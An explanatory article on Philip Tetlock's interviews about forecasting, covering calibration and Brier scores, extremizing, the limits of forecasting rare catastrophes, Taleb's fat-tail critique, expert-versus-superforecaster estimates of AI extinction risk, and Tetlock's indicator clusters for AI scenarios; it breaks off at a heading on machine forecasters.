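# Philip Tetlock's interviews on forecasting and catastrophic risk

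## Who is Philip Tetlock, and can a one-off event have a probability?

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how well people foresee political and economic events. He took his doctorate at Yale in 1979 and, according to the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, teaches in both psychology and management. He is best known for forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. In the largest tournament, he found that roughly the top 2% of forecasters stayed accurate in later years, and he called them superforecasters. He is also chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which gathers forecasts on AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, according to its *About FRI*.

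Philip Tetlock measures how well people forecast, which is useful to those who worry about wars, pandemics and other disasters. Since 2012, many interviewers have asked him how far his results apply. The first difficulty is that most of the events people want forecast will happen once or not at all, and it is not clear what a probability means for such an event.

### Experts first, then superforecasters

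Tetlock's research began with an argument about the Soviet Union. In 1984 he had just won tenure at Berkeley. American liberals feared that President Reagan was pushing Moscow towards retrenchment or even nuclear war, while conservatives thought the West could contain the Soviet system but never change it. Neither camp expected Gorbachev's reforms. Both could easily explain them afterwards, Tetlock recalled in *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a 2019 conversation at a conference of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. He decided to record experts' predictions before the outcomes were known.

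Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reported that when experts said they were 85% confident, they were right roughly 65% or 70% of the time, and some did considerably worse. It also found that well-read amateurs were about as accurate as specialists. On some kinds of question, the specialists struggled to beat a crude rule such as extending the latest trend. Tetlock has since made some effort to disown the conclusion that experts are useless.

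He calls that phase of his career cursing the darkness. He began lighting candles with the Good Judgment Project, the team he led with his wife, the psychologist Barbara Mellers. From 2011 to 2015 it competed against other university teams in a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and won. The topics included the Syrian civil war, Spanish bond yields and Greece's place in the eurozone.

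Four methods improved the forecasts. The first was selecting the best forecasters, who scored well on tests of fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar pattern puzzles), treated their beliefs as hypotheses, and were willing to try questions that others dismissed as unanswerable. The second was training, which covered base rates (how often events of a given kind have happened) and warned against both overconfidence and underconfidence, because people warned only about overconfidence overcorrect. The third was teamwork, in which members of good teams learned to question one another's assumptions without putting anyone on the defensive. Fourth, statisticians wrote algorithms that merged many forecasts into one.

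The project's website once attributed a 40% improvement in accuracy to picking talent, 10% to training, 10% to teamwork and perhaps 25% to algorithms. The philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo pointed this breakdown out to Robert Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and Wiblin asked Tetlock about it. In *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, Tetlock accepted the figures as "stylized facts", measured against the plain average of ordinary forecasters. The four figures can't be added together because they overlap. The 40% describes superforecasters who were already working in teams, so it overlaps with the figure for teamwork. The algorithms rely heavily on the best forecasters' latest forecasts, so their share overlaps with selection, although Tetlock thought 25% was about right with the superforecasters left out. He also said that a team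 trying to win uses every method at once, and that only follow-up experiments can show which ones helped.

Tetlock was just as careful with a well-known line from his book *Superforecasting*, that a commitment to revising one's beliefs predicts success about three times as well as intelligence does. That result was based on how often forecasters made small revisions, not on how open-minded they said they were. He also conceded that the comparison was unfair to intelligence, because nearly all the volunteers were bright.

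Tetlock has explained this work to different audiences. The online magazine Edge published *How To Win At Forecasting* (2012) during the IARPA tournament, with an introduction by Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel laureate who studied errors of judgement. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) taught a group of scientists, engineers and journalists that included Kahneman. That December he was the guest in EconTalk's *Philip Tetlock on Superforecasting* (2015). He first appeared with Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, and the economist Tyler Cowen questioned him in Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020). Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) covers his latest appearance, on a conference panel. His answers in these sources are spoken, and at one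 point in 2019 he warned Wiblin that he was thinking out loud.

| Date | Host | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2012 | Edge | Whether anyone can forecast politics well, and how to find out |
| Summer 2015 | Edge master class | A short course on tournaments, scoring and the lessons of history |
| 21 December 2015 | EconTalk, Russ Roberts | Probabilities for one-time events |
| November 2017 | 80,000 Hours, episode 15, Robert Wiblin | Catastrophes, and when to trust experts |
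| June 2019 | 80,000 Hours, episode 60, Robert Wiblin | Forecasting in public affairs and private life |
| 2019 | Effective Altruism Global, Nathan Labenz | The research in outline, and the long-term future |
| 26 March 2020 | Conversations with Tyler, Tyler Cowen | Whether the world is getting harder to predict |
| June 2026 | Harvard Kennedy School panel, with Ezra Karger | Forecasts in policymaking, and AI forecasters |

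### Scoring a probability

Tetlock judges forecasters on calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Resolution is how well a forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that don't.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Tetlock gives the example of Seattle, supposing that it rains there on 60% of days. A forecaster who says 60% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Tetlock told Wiblin that people want a forecaster who says 95% on the days when it rains and 5% on the days when it stays dry.

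The Brier score measures both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Over ten Seattle days with six wet ones, the forecaster who always says 60% has a squared gap of 0.16 on each wet day and 0.36 on each dry one, for an average of 0.24. The bold forecaster who gets every day right averages 0.0025, but a 95% forecast that fails has a squared gap of 0.9025. With two misses in ten, the bold forecaster averages 0.18, which is still better than 0.24. With three, the average rises to 0.27, which is worse.

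The Brier score is a fairly forgiving scoring rule. Under some other rules, a forecaster who gives 100% to something that doesn't happen receives an infinite penalty, which Tetlock described to the master class as "reputational death". His tournaments also scored forecasts over the whole life of a question, so people who moved towards the truth early did better than people who did so the day before it was resolved.

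Critics raised the Seattle problem as a serious objection to Tetlock's first book. He had divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain the world through one big idea, and foxes, who borrow from many, and had found that the foxes did better. The critics suspected that the foxes had done so only by keeping their forecasts near the middle of the scale. Tetlock checked and found that the foxes did make more moderate forecasts but also beat the hedgehogs on resolution, so their calibration did not come from refusing to commit themselves.

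### What could make a one-time forecast wrong?

All of this assumes that probabilities apply to such events. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives Greece a 20% chance of leaving the eurozone by a certain date, neither outcome can prove the forecast right or wrong, because nobody can rerun the year a hundred times and count the exits.

Tetlock and Russ Roberts discussed the meaning, reliability and usefulness of probabilities for one-time events, a central topic of their EconTalk episode. Tetlock had treated the matter as open three years earlier in *How to Win at Forecasting*, where he asked whether world politics is like a poker game or whether history poses problems of its own. He granted that one could make a good case for the second view, and presented the IARPA tournament as a way to explore the question.

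In the 2015 master class, Tetlock said that almost everyone with a college education accepts probabilities for coin tosses and card games, where the possible outcomes are well defined. He contrasted these with the question of whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the Milky Way, for which he could only give a range of 0.0001 to 0.9999. The tournament questions fall between these extremes. Each had to pass what he calls the clairvoyance test, which requires a question to be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer yes or no without asking what it meant.

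By 2019 Tetlock had an answer to the very intelligent people who, he told Wiblin, kept objecting that events like Brexit or a Greek exit were unique and so had no probabilities. He proposed putting all the events they call unique into one set, labelled "allegedly unique events", and testing whether anyone could make forecasts across the set that matched what happened. With hundreds of such events in the set, the best forecasters turned out to be pretty well calibrated, and they stayed good over time instead of sliding back towards the average as lucky forecasters would. "Maybe the allegedly unique events aren't so unique after all", he concluded, and perhaps there is "some recurrence component".

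This is a good argument, and it gives a one-time probability a meaning that a critic can test. A forecaster who says 70% places the event in a batch of which about 70% should come true, and is wrong if the batch comes out differently. But this tests the batch as a whole, and so the forecaster who assembled it. It does not settle whether 70% was the right number for Greece, since the Seattle forecaster's batch also passes the test perfectly.

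The argument has less force for events with no precedent at all. Tetlock explains the result by saying that the events in the pool were not truly unique. No country had left the eurozone, but governments had defaulted before, currency unions had broken up and politicians had patched together last-minute deals, and a forecaster could start from those cases. The finding is therefore a reason to call fewer events unique, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast the ones that are. And if ten questions in five hundred had no precedent, forecasters could have been badly wrong on all ten and still had a respectable average score. To rule that out, someone would have to score the unprecedented questions separately, and there would have to be enough of them.

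### How many shades of maybe?

In the 1980s, Tetlock heard an old joke from the psychologist Amos Tversky that people recognise only three probabilities: yes, no and maybe. Many psychologists thought the plausible limit was five to seven levels. Tetlock told Wiblin that the best forecasters could distinguish between 10 and 15 degrees of uncertainty on IARPA's questions, a result he credited to a paper by Jeffrey Friedman, Richard Zeckhauser, Mellers and others. In 2015 he gave a higher figure, more than 20, for the superforecasters' pooled judgement, which is finer than any individual's. He did not think they could make such fine distinctions on every question.

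Such distinctions are meaningful only if they carry information. If the events someone rates at 60% come true as often as those they rate at 70%, rounding both to the same number would lose nothing.

Kahneman suggested in the master class that finely graded probabilities come mostly from revising earlier estimates, and Tetlock agreed. Nobody would give 58% as a first estimate of Hillary Clinton's chances of becoming president, but a forecaster who already has her at 60% can sensibly drop to 58% after reading a mildly damaging report about her emails.

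### Five advisers who all say 70%

Tetlock's favourite illustration is the hunt for Osama bin Laden. In early 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him their estimates of the probability that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. As Tetlock recounts the meeting, the estimates ran from about 35% to 95%, with a median near 75%, and Obama said that it sounded like a coin flip. Tetlock suggested that if friends had given Obama the same spread of numbers on a basketball game, he would have called it three to one. The political scientist Robert Axelrod interpreted the remark more kindly. He thought Obama meant only that the matter was unsettled and that the decision was his to make.

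In the version of the story Tetlock gave in his 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours, every adviser tells the president 0.7. If the advisers have all read the same file, the president should believe about 0.7, because five estimates from the same evidence tell him no more than one. But if one adviser has satellite pictures, another has an informant, a third has broken a code, and none of them has talked to the others, each is missing evidence that the rest hold. Most people sense that the combined figure should then be more extreme than 0.7. How much more extreme depends on how far the evidence overlaps. The problem doesn't include that information, so Tetlock calls the answer "mathematically indeterminate". Statisticians can estimate it, though, when they have thousands of forecasters and hundreds of scored questions.

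In the tournament, their algorithm turned 0.7 into roughly 0.85. Forecasters call this extremizing, which means pushing a pooled forecast away from the middle and towards 0 or 1.

The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 0.7 means odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Suppose the advisers all start from even odds, and each one's evidence is 2.33 times as probable if bin Laden is in the house as if he is not. (Statisticians call that number a likelihood ratio.) The likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so two advisers give odds of 2.33 × 2.33, or 5.44 to 1, which is a probability of 0.845. That is almost exactly the tournament's adjusted figure, so the algorithm gave a crowd that agreed on 0.7 about the same weight as two independent advisers. Five advisers with entirely separate evidence would bring the odds to about 69 to 1, or nearly 99%.

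The result depends heavily on the even odds at the start. If everyone had started at 90%, and separate evidence had lowered each adviser's estimate to 70%, combining two advisers' evidence would give about 38%. In the master class, Tetlock and Axelrod agreed that diverse evidence had to push the shared estimate up. That is true only if the starting point was lower than the estimate, as it surely was for any particular house in Pakistan.

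Extremizing helped to win the tournament, but it is risky. Moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.85 cuts the Brier penalty from 0.09 to about 0.02 if the event happens and raises it from 0.49 to 0.72 if it does not, so the move improves the expected score only if such events happen more than about 77% of the time. Tetlock told Labenz that the method "did occasionally crash and burn". His example was questions with a deadline, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would fall by a given date. The probability should drift down as the deadline approaches, but sometimes the forecasts dropped too fast and something happened at the last minute. The method also does not suit groups whose members already share what they know. Tetlock said in 2017 that extremizing the judgements of superforecaster teams "wasn't a good idea", a remark preserved in a listener's notes, *Calibration Training App*.

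Wiblin asked him in 2019 whether the technique had simply raised the project's chances of coming first and of coming last. Tetlock did not dismiss the idea. He said he had always been nervous about extremizing and was startled by how extreme the algorithm's forecasts were compared with his own hunches. The settings suited IARPA's questions from 2011 to 2015, under a scoring rule that penalized false alarms and missed alarms alike. They could fail in a more volatile period, and anyone strongly averse to one of those two errors would need to change them.

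## What did Tetlock say forecasting can tell us about catastrophes?

Tetlock's findings come from questions that resolved fairly soon and could plausibly have gone either way. A nuclear war between great powers is far less likely in any given year, and it may arise from conditions unlike any that forecasters have learned from. When Wiblin pressed him on such risks in the 2019 interview for 80,000 Hours, Tetlock offered some partial remedies but said of the overall problem, "we don't have a solution to it".

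### Why are rare disasters so hard to score?

Forecasters learn by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Very rare events give them few chances to do this, and after human extinction nobody would be left to do it. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster may expect some disasters only once in 300,000 or 400,000 years, which "requires a lot of patience from the research sponsors". Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of a disaster at 1 in 300,000 and another puts it at 1 in 3,000. Over 80 years, the first forecast implies a 99.97% chance that the disaster won't happen, and the second implies about 97%. Eighty years without the disaster would therefore be little evidence of which forecaster is more accurate, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

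Tournaments also give people little reason to think hard about small probabilities. Tetlock told Wiblin that they reward forecasters for skill on events with a chance of between 5% and 95%. The reason lies in the Brier score. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), so an error adds (q − p)² to the expected score. Reporting 70% when the truth is 60% adds 0.01. Tetlock's example was the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Confusing those two adds only about 10⁻¹⁰, so a contestant has almost no incentive to work on telling them apart. Yet if eight billion lives are at stake, a probability of 1 in 100,000 means 80,000 expected deaths, while 1 in a billion means eight.

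IARPA wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, so its question writers picked events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, according to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). For rarer events, the paper suggests logarithmic scoring because it severely punishes forecasters for dismissing something that then happens. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000 and the forecaster says 1 in a billion, the expected logarithmic penalty is only about 0.00008 (using natural logarithms), but that is roughly 800,000 times the Brier penalty. Almost all of it comes from the one case in 100,000 when the event occurs, so logarithmic scoring improves the incentive but doesn't supply the missing feedback.

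When Wiblin asked which of his findings was most likely to be wrong, Tetlock first raised sudden breaks in history. "I think when you hit historical discontinuity, I'm not sure there are superforecasters", he said, and acknowledged that it would be awkward if they vanished when people most needed them. His example was the First World War. Some people in 1910 thought a war between the great powers was possible, but virtually nobody foresaw how lethal it would be, and it led to the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and a second war. With enough people making predictions, a few would have been right by luck.

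This was a hunch. His tournaments had shown that good forecasters stay good from year to year, but not whether they stay good when the pattern of events changes. If the hunch is right, it weakens the case for relying on superforecasters for early warnings, and Tetlock said he would be doing the world a disservice if he implied that they could sound the alarm on everything.

### What can forecasters do without feedback?

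One remedy is to check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. Someone who gives a higher chance of dying in a car accident than of dying from any cause has made a mistake, and an examiner can see it without knowing either true figure. Tetlock also suggested grouping rare risks into broader categories of events that happen often enough to score forecasts, and then breaking the categories down again. If experience supports a 2% chance for a whole class of disasters, a forecaster can't give the individual disasters chances that imply 5% for the class.

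These checks can identify incoherent forecasters, but not coherent ones who are wrong. Someone who puts the probability of nuclear war at 1% and of any war at 10% passes, and so does someone who puts them at 0.001% and 0.01%. Tetlock also mentioned using sets of short-term questions whose answers shift the probability of a long-term scenario, but he did not consider this a solution either.

He also suggested lowering the threshold for raising an alarm. Venture capitalists back many companies that fail because they can't bear to miss the next Google, and a government could similarly act on quite low probabilities of certain disasters. Tetlock and colleagues later drew curves showing how this increases false alarms, using rough estimates of how well superforecasters and regular forecasters tell real signals from false ones on IARPA-style questions.

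| Share of real threats caught | Superforecasters' false-alarm rate | Regular forecasters' false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

Superforecasters do better than regular forecasters whatever share of threats a government wants to catch, but a government that insists on catching 99% gets little from their skill because it will respond to nearly everything. The rarity of real threats makes this worse. If one in a thousand candidate threats were real, superforecasters would raise about 160 false alarms to have an even chance of catching it, and regular forecasters about 310. For a 99% chance, superforecasters would raise about 900 and regular forecasters about 960. These figures are optimistic because they depend on the assumption that people judge one-in-a-thousand threats as well as they judge questions near the middle of the probability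 scale.

### Does skill last for decades?

Wiblin raised an objection from the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thought Tetlock was too pessimistic about long-range forecasts. He argued that superforecasters had beaten other people in nearly every domain anyone had tried, so it was reasonable to expect them to do better over decades too, even before there were data to prove it.

Tetlock accepted the premise. The questions had ranged from Arctic sea ice to Colombian narco-terrorism to the gap between Spanish and German bond yields, and nobody could be an expert in more than one or two of those. He said the key issue was how quickly chance compounds. He recalled the statistician Persi Diaconis asking how many times one must shuffle a new deck before all information about its order is lost. Tetlock remembered the answer as five or six, and the podcast's editors corrected it to seven. He said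 history doesn't get a full shuffle every year and has "substantial pockets of stability", but at some point even the best possible forecast will be very close to a guess.

Beckstead's argument is about how superforecasters compare with other people, while Tetlock's is about how much anyone can know. Beckstead could be right that the skill is general, and it could still be useless for forecasts 50 years ahead, just as a brilliant card player has no advantage over a poor one after seven shuffles. Tetlock expected superforecasters to do poorly a generation or a century ahead. At five to ten years, he thought they might have some advantage, but an "increasingly small" one.

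In the 2017 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock gave another reason for caution about how far skill carries over. He said that calibration training transfers only modestly from one subject to another, and advised people to practise on questions close to the ones they care about. Beckstead was relying on talent, though, and this evidence is about training.

Wiblin replied that the horizon depends on the question. He said nobody can name Britain's prime minister 50 years ahead, but one might say something about which party will be in power or how fast computer chips will be. Tetlock agreed that some processes are regular enough to extrapolate, and said he believed astronomers who forecast that the sun will destroy life on Earth billions of years from now. He described shorter horizons for technology. He thought hardly anyone was considering nuclear weapons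 before about 1930, and that the warning to President Roosevelt that Einstein signed in 1939 concerned only about the next five years, at a time when the basic theory already existed.

Past long-range forecasts have not settled the dispute, partly because forecasters stated them badly. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed forecasts of ten years or more for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge, the information needed to check them was often hard to find, and forecasters rarely said how confident they were. One checkable forecast, made in 1980, was that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was close, at about 6.1 billion, but population changes slowly, and Wiblin's point holds for slow processes of this kind.

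Tetlock did have some old forecasts with probabilities attached. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed judgements that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the risk of various changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these periods ended in 2022. The researchers gave the forecasters "a sporting chance" by choosing things that seldom change. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting shifts in national borders.

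This is an exception to Tetlock's older finding that specialists are no more accurate than well-read amateurs, on a subject that matters for catastrophe. It gives Beckstead's argument only limited support. It suggests that some people can forecast more accurately than others over long periods, but the advantage came from knowing about nuclear programmes, whereas his argument requires a general forecasting skill. The generalists also weren't superforecasters, whom Tetlock identified only in the 2010s. And a study of slow-moving variables provides little evidence about sudden breaks in history.

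### Would more alarming forecasters be better?

Tyler Cowen interviewed Tetlock for Conversations with Tyler in March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading, and opened by questioning whether forecasters should aim for accuracy. He asked whether the world would have been better off with "a few more extreme nuts" who were usually wrong but kept insisting that people should fear the next pandemic. He suggested that society may need a portfolio of forecasters that makes it aware of extreme possibilities.

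Tetlock replied that mainstream epidemiologists had already been warning of a disaster of this kind for about 20 years. He cited a 2007 warning that the SARS-like viruses in horseshoe bats, together with a taste for exotic meat, were a time bomb. Cowen responded that if accurate warnings existed and nobody acted on them, forecasters needed to be more entertaining. He proposed giving them "uppers" to make them overconfident.

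Tetlock answered with the story of the boy who cried wolf. Epidemiologists could have announced each year that there was a 30%, 40% or 50% chance of a virus jumping to humans, and each year it would not have happened. The arithmetic supports his comparison, because if the chance really were 40% a year, ten years in a row without a jump would occur about 0.6% of the time. By the tenth year, the public would have good reason to ignore the epidemiologists.

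But this does not answer Cowen's point that the warnings before COVID-19 were sound and still failed, so being right is not enough to make people listen. Tetlock himself treated the choice as an open question on Twitter in May 2020. He called it "dilemmas all the way down" and asked whether exaggeration gains attention in the short term but loses credibility later.

His 2022 article with Lu and Mellers contains a better reply. They imagine a president whose intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019 raise his estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and ask whether he would be more likely to act if he had numerical evidence of the briefers' past accuracy. On this view, a public track record could persuade leaders to act, as Cowen wanted vividness to do. The idea is plausible, but Tetlock, Lu and Mellers offer it as a thought experiment and don't have a case of a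 leader who acted on a small probability because the forecaster had a good score.

### What do yes-or-no forecasts leave out?

Nassim Taleb, the former options trader who wrote *The Black Swan*, has a more technical objection. He and Tetlock worked on a joint paper in 2013 and later quarrelled at length in public. The serious part of their dispute concerns the difference between how likely an event is and how much harm it does. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) gives the example of a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. His boss is furious, but the trader is being consistent, because he thinks a rise is more likely but a fall could be enormous.

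Tournament questions usually ask for the probability that something passes a threshold K, such as a million deaths. Call this P(K). People deciding how much to spend on protection also need to know the expected loss from events beyond the threshold, or G(K). Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, relate the two as follows:

G(K) = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

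The first term counts every event past the threshold as if it did exactly K of damage, and the integral adds the damage beyond K. When extreme values are very rare, as with human height, the integral becomes small compared with the first term at high thresholds. Pandemics and wars have fat tails, meaning the largest cases are so much bigger than the others that they dominate the total. For these events, the integral can be much larger than the first term.

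An invented example shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that among pandemics that kill at least a million people, the chance of at least x million deaths is 1/x^α, with tolls capped at eight billion. If α is 0.8, the average toll is about 26 million. If α is 0.5, it is about 178 million. (Taleb and colleagues put the true value for pandemics well below 1.) A forecaster could know the exact probability that a pandemic will kill at least a million people without knowing which value of α is right.

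Taleb had already applied the argument to COVID-19 in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020). He wrote it with Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo, and it attacked the single-number forecasts that many research groups issued at the start of the pandemic. The three later called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers answered that they had set out to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve soon, never to measure the tails of distributions. They compared Taleb to someone who dismisses a 30% improvement in eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away.

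They also conceded that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to "fall toward zero for increasingly rare events", and that nobody had tested whether superforecaster teams could forecast such events at all. They insisted only that neither side knew how rare an event must be before the methods stop helping.

Tetlock and his coauthors argued that Taleb also needs probability judgments to decide which threats to take seriously. Taleb wants precautions against threats that could ruin whole systems, but he admits that some claims of risk are frivolous. Somebody has to judge which claims are too improbable to bother with, or anyone with a frightening story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and colleagues replied that one should study the whole distribution and what generates it, and they challenged Tetlock to show that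 refining the odds of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a practical difference.

Taleb's mathematics shows that a single yes-or-no question is a poor guide to expected harm, but forecasters can ask more than one. In the invented example, a second question about whether deaths will pass 100 million would distinguish the two worlds, because 2.5% of the million-death pandemics reach that level in one and 10% in the other. Tetlock and his co-authors accept that tail risks call for forecasts of the full range of outcomes. But each higher threshold concerns a rarer event, so nobody can score the questions that would answer Taleb's objection.

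Human extinction is unusual because its death toll would be everyone alive, so a yes-or-no question fits it well and Taleb's complaint is much weaker. The lack of feedback is still a problem.

### What happened when forecasters tried it?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Tetlock helped to lead. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in particular dangers. They estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, then debated their estimates to try to find out why they disagreed and whether argument could lead them to agree.

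*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* summarizes 80,000 Hours' discussion of the results with the economist Ezra Karger, the institute's research director. On average, AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. Extensive debate did little to narrow the gap.

If the experts' 3% were correct, the superforecasters' error would worsen their Brier score by only about 0.0007, the same amount as saying 62.6% when the truth is 60%. But the error would be very large for a government deciding how much to spend on prevention.

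Both groups put the chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 at around 90%, so doubts about the technology don't explain the gap either. In his research on these disagreements, Karger found that sceptics tend to expect gradual change and a world that withstands shocks, while worried experts expect more abrupt shifts. The two groups also disagreed about how well humanity would coordinate and regulate AI. These are beliefs about how history works, and nothing happened during the few months of argument that could test them.

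The institute could score the tournament questions that had nearer dates. When it checked them in September 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. That is a reason to trust the superforecasters' low figure less, to the extent that it rested on slow progress. It isn't a reason to adopt the experts' figure, because the experts had also underestimated progress, and because both groups already expected powerful AI and disagreed about what would happen afterwards.

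## What did Tetlock say about AI?

A few months of debate could not settle how dangerous AI will be by 2100. To get around this problem, Tetlock looks for signs that should appear much sooner if a scenario is coming, and in 2019 he used AI as his example. He also discusses AI in his interviews as a rival to human forecasters, and his view of that has changed more than his view of the risk.

### Early signs of a distant scenario

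Tetlock calls the method Bayesian question clustering. A cluster is the set of short-term questions that bear on one scenario. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he said the longest forecasts in his IARPA work covered 18 to 24 months. He wanted people who plan for 2050 to get some feedback within that time too.

Tetlock showed the audience two clusters. The first concerned a "fourth industrial revolution" in which AI displaces white-collar workers on a large scale by 2040 or 2050. If the world was heading that way in 2015, one might have expected a computer to beat the world Go champion in 2016. He said this had happened and had raised the probability of the scenario "a little bit".

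The second scenario was widespread autonomous robotic warfare by 2025, with machines launching attacks without human direction. Experts had given each indicator a likelihood ratio. Two notable indicators were that Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics, would complete an army land navigation course without a tether by 2020 (a ratio of 2.5), and that an unmanned aircraft would beat a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by 2020 (2.0).

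A ratio of 2.5 means that the robot is 2.5 times as likely to succeed in a world where autonomous warfare is coming as in one where it isn't. Tetlock gave no starting probability for autonomous warfare, so this illustration uses 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 2.5 gives 0.278, a probability of about 22%. If the aircraft also wins its dogfight, multiplying by 2.0 gives odds of 0.556, a probability of about 36%.

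A missed indicator should lower the probability, but the ratio alone doesn't determine by how much. Suppose the robot had a 50% chance of finishing the course if the scenario was coming and a 20% chance otherwise. Its chances of failing are then 50% and 80%, so a failure multiplies the odds by 0.625 and lowers a 10% probability to about 6.5%. But chances of 5% and 2% also have a ratio of 2.5, and a failure would then lower the probability only to 9.7%. Anyone using a cluster therefore needs both probabilities for every question.

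The 36% also depends on the two indicators being independent, apart from their link to the scenario. They probably aren't, because better machine vision or a bigger Pentagon budget would help both the robot and the aircraft. If the robot's success made the aircraft's certain, the second result would add nothing and the answer would stay at 22%. Similarly, if President Obama's advisers had all read the same file on bin Laden, their estimates would not have been independent.

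It is also unclear how far to trust the ratios. Labenz asked whether they came from correlations among forecasters, and Tetlock said that experts simply specified them. He didn't claim that the list was correct. He also told Labenz that experts are good at generating questions but that he was "not so sure" about their answers, which would include these ratios. Forecasters would know by 2020 whether the robot had finished its course, but checking whether 2.5 was the right ratio would require following many such clusters to the end.

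### How did the indicators turn out?

The deadlines have passed for all the indicators Tetlock mentioned.

| Indicator | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world Go champion | 2016 | Yes, by Tetlock's count: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion |
| Driverless Ubers carry paying passengers in Las Vegas | 2018 | No: Uber suspended its road tests that March, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona |
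| IBM's Watson beats the best medical diagnosticians | 2018 | No |
| Software takes over half of US accounting jobs | 2020 | No |
| Atlas completes an army navigation course | 2020 | Apparently not: there is no known report that it did |
| An unmanned aircraft wins a simulated dogfight | 2020 | Yes: an AI pilot beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in a US military contest in August 2020 |

Tetlock also listed spending of more than $155 billion on robotics in 2020, but whether spending exceeded that amount depends on what counts as robotics.

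In the warfare cluster, one of the two strongest indicators came true and the other apparently did not. With the illustrative numbers above, these results multiply the odds by 0.625 and 2, which raises a 10% probability to about 12%.

The scenario is hard to score because "widespread" has no clear threshold. Drones caused a large share of the casualties in Ukraine in 2025, and some could home in on a target by themselves at the end of their flight, but people still piloted most of them. The scenario had not happened by the end of that year if it requires machines that attack without human direction, as Tetlock described. Someone who counted the homing drones could argue that it had, so the question would fail his clairvoyance test.

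The white-collar scenario extends decades into the future, but most of its early indicators did not occur by their deadlines. This fits Tetlock's remark in 2019 that the future was coming "more slowly than some people might have thought in 2015". Since then, forecasters have erred in the other direction. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, as both superforecasters and domain experts did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. One of his examples is that in the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. Each of these seven famous mathematics problems has a $1 million prize.

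Tetlock could be right about 2015 to 2019, and the situation could still look very different in 2026. The experts chose milestones in driving, diagnosis, accounting and robotics, but the fastest progress came in language models, which none of the indicators he mentioned would have measured directly. A cluster of indicators can miss a scenario that comes about in a way the experts didn't consider.

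### Does Tetlock give his own estimate of AI risk?

Tetlock does not seem to have given a probability of an AI catastrophe in his interviews, though in 2019 and 2020 he discussed AI's effects on jobs, war and forecasting. He explained his general reluctance to give his own views in a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, when Wiblin asked him about climate change. Tetlock said he had learned never to pose as an expert on anything his forecasters were forecasting. He called himself "a process guy" and asked why anyone should care about his opinion.

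Tetlock said on Conversations with Tyler that he entered his own forecasting tournament in 2012, when the project's algorithm was pooling everyone's forecasts and beating 99.8% of the forecasters. He could have copied the pooled forecast and finished near the top. Instead, he researched some questions where he thought it was too aggressive, tried to correct it, and finished in the middle of the superforecasters.

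If his corrections made the pooled forecast worse on ordinary questions, there is little reason to want his personal estimate of AI risk. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is not his own.

### Could machines forecast politics?

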